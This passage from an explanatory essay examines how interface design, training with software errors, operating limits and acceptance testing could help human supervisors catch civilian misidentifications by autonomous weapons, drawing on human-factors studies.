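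Simpler changes to alerts can help with perception. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested 30 people in an armoured-vehicle simulator and reported higher awareness when enemy vehicles were announced by both sound and a map than by either alone. But an alert draws attention only to things the software has found, so it would not warn an operator about a child on a bicycle whom the software has not marked.

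### Keeping people active, and asking them first

Another approach is to give supervisors tasks to do before an alarm goes off. According to Puscas, the British defence ministry's concepts centre has suggested interfaces that require operators to search for particular objects and to examine boundaries and anomalies. Endsley told her that the tasks have to be meaningful. Pressing a key every five minutes would show only that the supervisor was awake, whereas finding every house near the road would leave them better informed when the truck arrived. Reconnaissance operators in studies she cites wanted to "fly the camera" and leave the aircraft's movements to the machine, a division of work that would let a supervisor look beyond the red box.

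In the experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, people who classified soldiers themselves got fewer right and felt more stress than people who confirmed the drones' labels. The missions lasted only five minutes, too short to show whether active work prevents boredom during a long shift.

An army could also hide the software's label until the supervisor has recorded a judgment. The supervisor might see only a plain box around the pickup and have to decide whether it is a lawful target. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) on a harmless task, choosing ingredients for healthier meals with help from a simulated AI. They compared ordinary explanations with several designs that made people stop and think, including one that required an answer before showing the AI's. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice but did not eliminate it, and people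 liked them less.

Recording a first answer doesn't stop people from abandoning it. The volunteers in Holbrook's experiment answered first, and when the robot disagreed, they changed their answer more than half the time. A stricter rule would lock the supervisor's answer and allow an attack only if it matched the software's.

The 2024 vehicle experiment gives a rough idea of what locking in people's answers before they see the software's advice might achieve. When practising without advice, the students chose correctly about 83% of the time. Later, with the more transparent display, they rejected 73% of the wrong advice and accepted 91% of the correct advice. If those rates applied to 100 nominated targets, ten of them civilian, people who saw the advice first would approve an average of 2.7 civilian targets and reject about eight lawful ones. People who locked in their answers first would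 approve an average of 1.7 civilian targets and reject about 15 lawful ones. The real gain could be smaller, because the practice missions may have been easier than the ones the software got wrong, and choosing a vehicle is very different from judging a person.

Independent judgment also takes longer. The students needed about 14 seconds to make a correct decision without advice, so most of them would still have been thinking when the drone fired. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found evidence of a similar trade-off in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. People seemed to examine information more closely without a recommendation, but they decided faster and more accurately with one. Asking for a judgment first mainly protects comprehension, because the supervisor has to interpret the scene before a label suggests an interpretation. It makes most sense for pickups and people, because there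 is usually time and the label is hardest to check.

### Practising with failures

Letting supervisors experience software errors during training seems to work better than only warning them about errors. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained people to run a simulated life-support system with a program that diagnosed faults. Some trainees encountered wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that the program could fail. Those who had encountered failures later checked the program's advice more thoroughly. The researchers concluded that the training reduced the risk of complacency but did not remove it. More checking also doesn't necessarily catch more errors, since a person can look at the right screen and still misread it.

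Midwood recommends practising with false alarms, missed detections, lost links and conflicting recommendations. This would have suited the Patriot crews, whose fixed drills gave them little experience of doubtful tracks. In the farmland case, an instructor could show supervisors irrigation pipes labelled as rockets, and rockets that the software had missed. Such training might help supervisors understand both the scene and the weapon. It would need repeating after each software update, because the update may change which mistakes the software makes.

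The effects could also fade if the software is so accurate that a supervisor encounters only one real error every 25 days, as in the earlier example. Airport security deals with a similar problem by inserting pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. An army could plant one false label a day, so that the supervisor would encounter 26 errors in 25 days instead of one. It would have to keep the planted images completely separate from the weapon's controls, and a supervisor might dismiss a real civilian as another test.

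Puscas reports that some people stay alert better than others, so armies can select for this ability, but that errors still increase after long periods of supervision, even among selected and trained people. Experience may also help less than instructors hope. In Pei and colleagues' simulator study, skilled participants scored higher on awareness than beginners. The difference was not statistically significant, though a trial with 30 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

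### Needing to know less

The measures described so far all depend on a person noticing something in time, but an operating limit can protect civilians even if the supervisor is looking at the wrong screen.

Suppose civilian vehicles pass along a farm road at random, one every half hour on average. A drone that patrols the road for an hour will meet two on average, with a 14% chance (e⁻²) of meeting none. If someone first checks that the road is clear and the drone patrols for only five minutes, there is an 85% chance (e^(−1/6)) that no civilian vehicle arrives. If the army widens the hour-long patrol to three such roads, the drone will meet six civilian vehicles on average, and the same supervisor has to recognise all of them on the same display.

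Limits on area and time mostly reduce the need for projection, because the supervisor has less to foresee. Restricting targets to tanks reduces the need for comprehension. Giving each supervisor fewer drones helps with perception, because there are fewer scenes to watch. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, ground operators found three drones fairly manageable but had more difficulty controlling more than six.

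A cap on the number of attacks works differently, by limiting how often a weapon can repeat a mistake. If the weapon's software confuses irrigation pipes with rocket tubes, then without a cap it may attack every farmer who is moving pipe that week. A drone that must stop after one attack can kill the people in only one truck before someone has a chance to inspect the wreckage. If nobody inspects it, later attacks may repeat the mistake.

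Shorter missions may also help supervisors stay alert. In one experiment reviewed by Hinss and colleagues, drivers' attention had declined within 20 minutes. But a supervisor who runs twelve five-minute flights in a row still spends an hour at the console, so the army would also have to provide breaks.

Even with these limits, someone has to know that the road was clear and that the area contains no villages, though a planner can find this out without the time pressure of a countdown. The limits also have to hold in combat. A drone that relies on satellite navigation can stray outside its permitted area if the enemy jams or falsifies the signal, so it needs a second way to fix its position, or an instruction to stop attacking when its position is uncertain. The UN experts' text includes limits of this kind but sets no numbers, which leaves each army to decide how small an area or how short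 a flight is enough.

### What the limits cost an army

A drone limited to five-minute patrols needs twelve launches to cover an hour. Assigning fewer drones to each supervisor also requires more supervisors for the same fleet. These limits may make the weapon no longer worth having, depending on why the army wanted autonomy.

Air defences lose little under tight operating limits, because they guard a small area against objects that are plainly weapons, and their value comes from their speed. Ukrainian drones that guide themselves on the final approach also seem to lose little. They attack only the one object a pilot has just chosen, which is close to the tightest limit anyone has proposed. Even so, by Bondar's account, the guidance could make them several times as likely to hit.

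People who defend autonomous weapons can therefore accept many limits without giving up their case. Wood regards limits on time and area as part of using a weapon lawfully. Puscas, who takes neither side, writes that full autonomy is not desirable even for military efficiency. But limits would remove some of the weapons' advantages. If a drone can attack only what a person has already picked out, an army cannot use it to find trucks nobody has seen, far behind the front and beyond radio range. Hepworth and colleagues, who think meaningful human control makes people micromanage machines, would probably think that requiring a person to approve every target wastes the machines' abilities.

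Critics worry instead that the limits would not last. If Suchman is right that each round of automation creates pressure for the next, armies will be tempted to loosen them. Physical limits, such as a small fuel tank, are hard to loosen in the middle of a war, but it takes only a few minutes to change a software setting that restricts a drone to tank targets or to one road. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, which shows how strong the demand for speed can become.

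That pressure is a reason to set the limits before a war and to make senior officers answer for changing them, but it doesn't show that limited weapons are useless. A commander who is tempted to loosen the limits must think the weapon would be more useful without them, and the added usefulness would come from the attacks the supervisor would know least about.

### What an acceptance test would measure

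An army could find out whether its combination of interface, training and operating limits works by testing the supervisor and the weapon together before it accepts the system. The main result would be the share of wrongly nominated civilian targets that supervisors failed to stop. The testers should also count the lawful targets that supervisors rejected, since someone who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Running the same scenes with the software alone and with people alone would show how much the supervisor adds.

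The time to stop an attack should be measured from when evidence of a mistake appears on the screen until the weapon has turned away, including any delay on the radio link. An average would hide the dangerous cases. If nine supervisors take five seconds and the tenth takes 15, the average is six seconds, which looks safe even though the tenth supervisor's drone has fired.

Testers could measure awareness by pausing the simulation and asking where the bicycle is, what the label is based on and where the truck will be at impact. They should also ask what the drone will do next. Asking supervisors to rate their own awareness would not be enough. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency improved people's answers when the simulation paused but did not change how they rated their own awareness.

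These tests must use a realistic load, with trained supervisors near the end of a shift, the full number of drones, poor video and somebody playing an enemy who is trying to deceive the software. Realistic tests take a long time when errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that supervisors miss fewer than one wrong target in 20, they would have to catch 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.9%). If one target in 1,000 is wrong and each supervisor checks 40 a day, that takes about 1,475 supervisor-days, or three weeks for 100 supervisors working five days a week. Testers could plant more errors to save time, but supervisors who meet an error every hour will be more alert than they would be in war, so the test would overstate how many errors they would catch.

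The army would still have to set a passing score. It could require supervisors to let through fewer civilian targets than the people who do the job now, and to clearly outperform the software alone. A supervisor who adds nothing in the test is unlikely to add much on a night shift ten weeks into a war.

Military organisations have published some of the research behind such a test. Chen's model came from an army laboratory, and Australian defence scientists contributed to the pooled analysis of transparency experiments. The Pentagon released the Defense Science Board's findings on Patriot, including how many missiles and friendly aircraft the system engaged. These publications do not report how often trained supervisors of an autonomous weapon missed civilian targets at a realistic workload. Armies that have such figures may keep them secret so that enemies cannot learn how to fool the software.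 They could publish the miss rate and the number of weapons per supervisor without revealing which images caused the mistakes.
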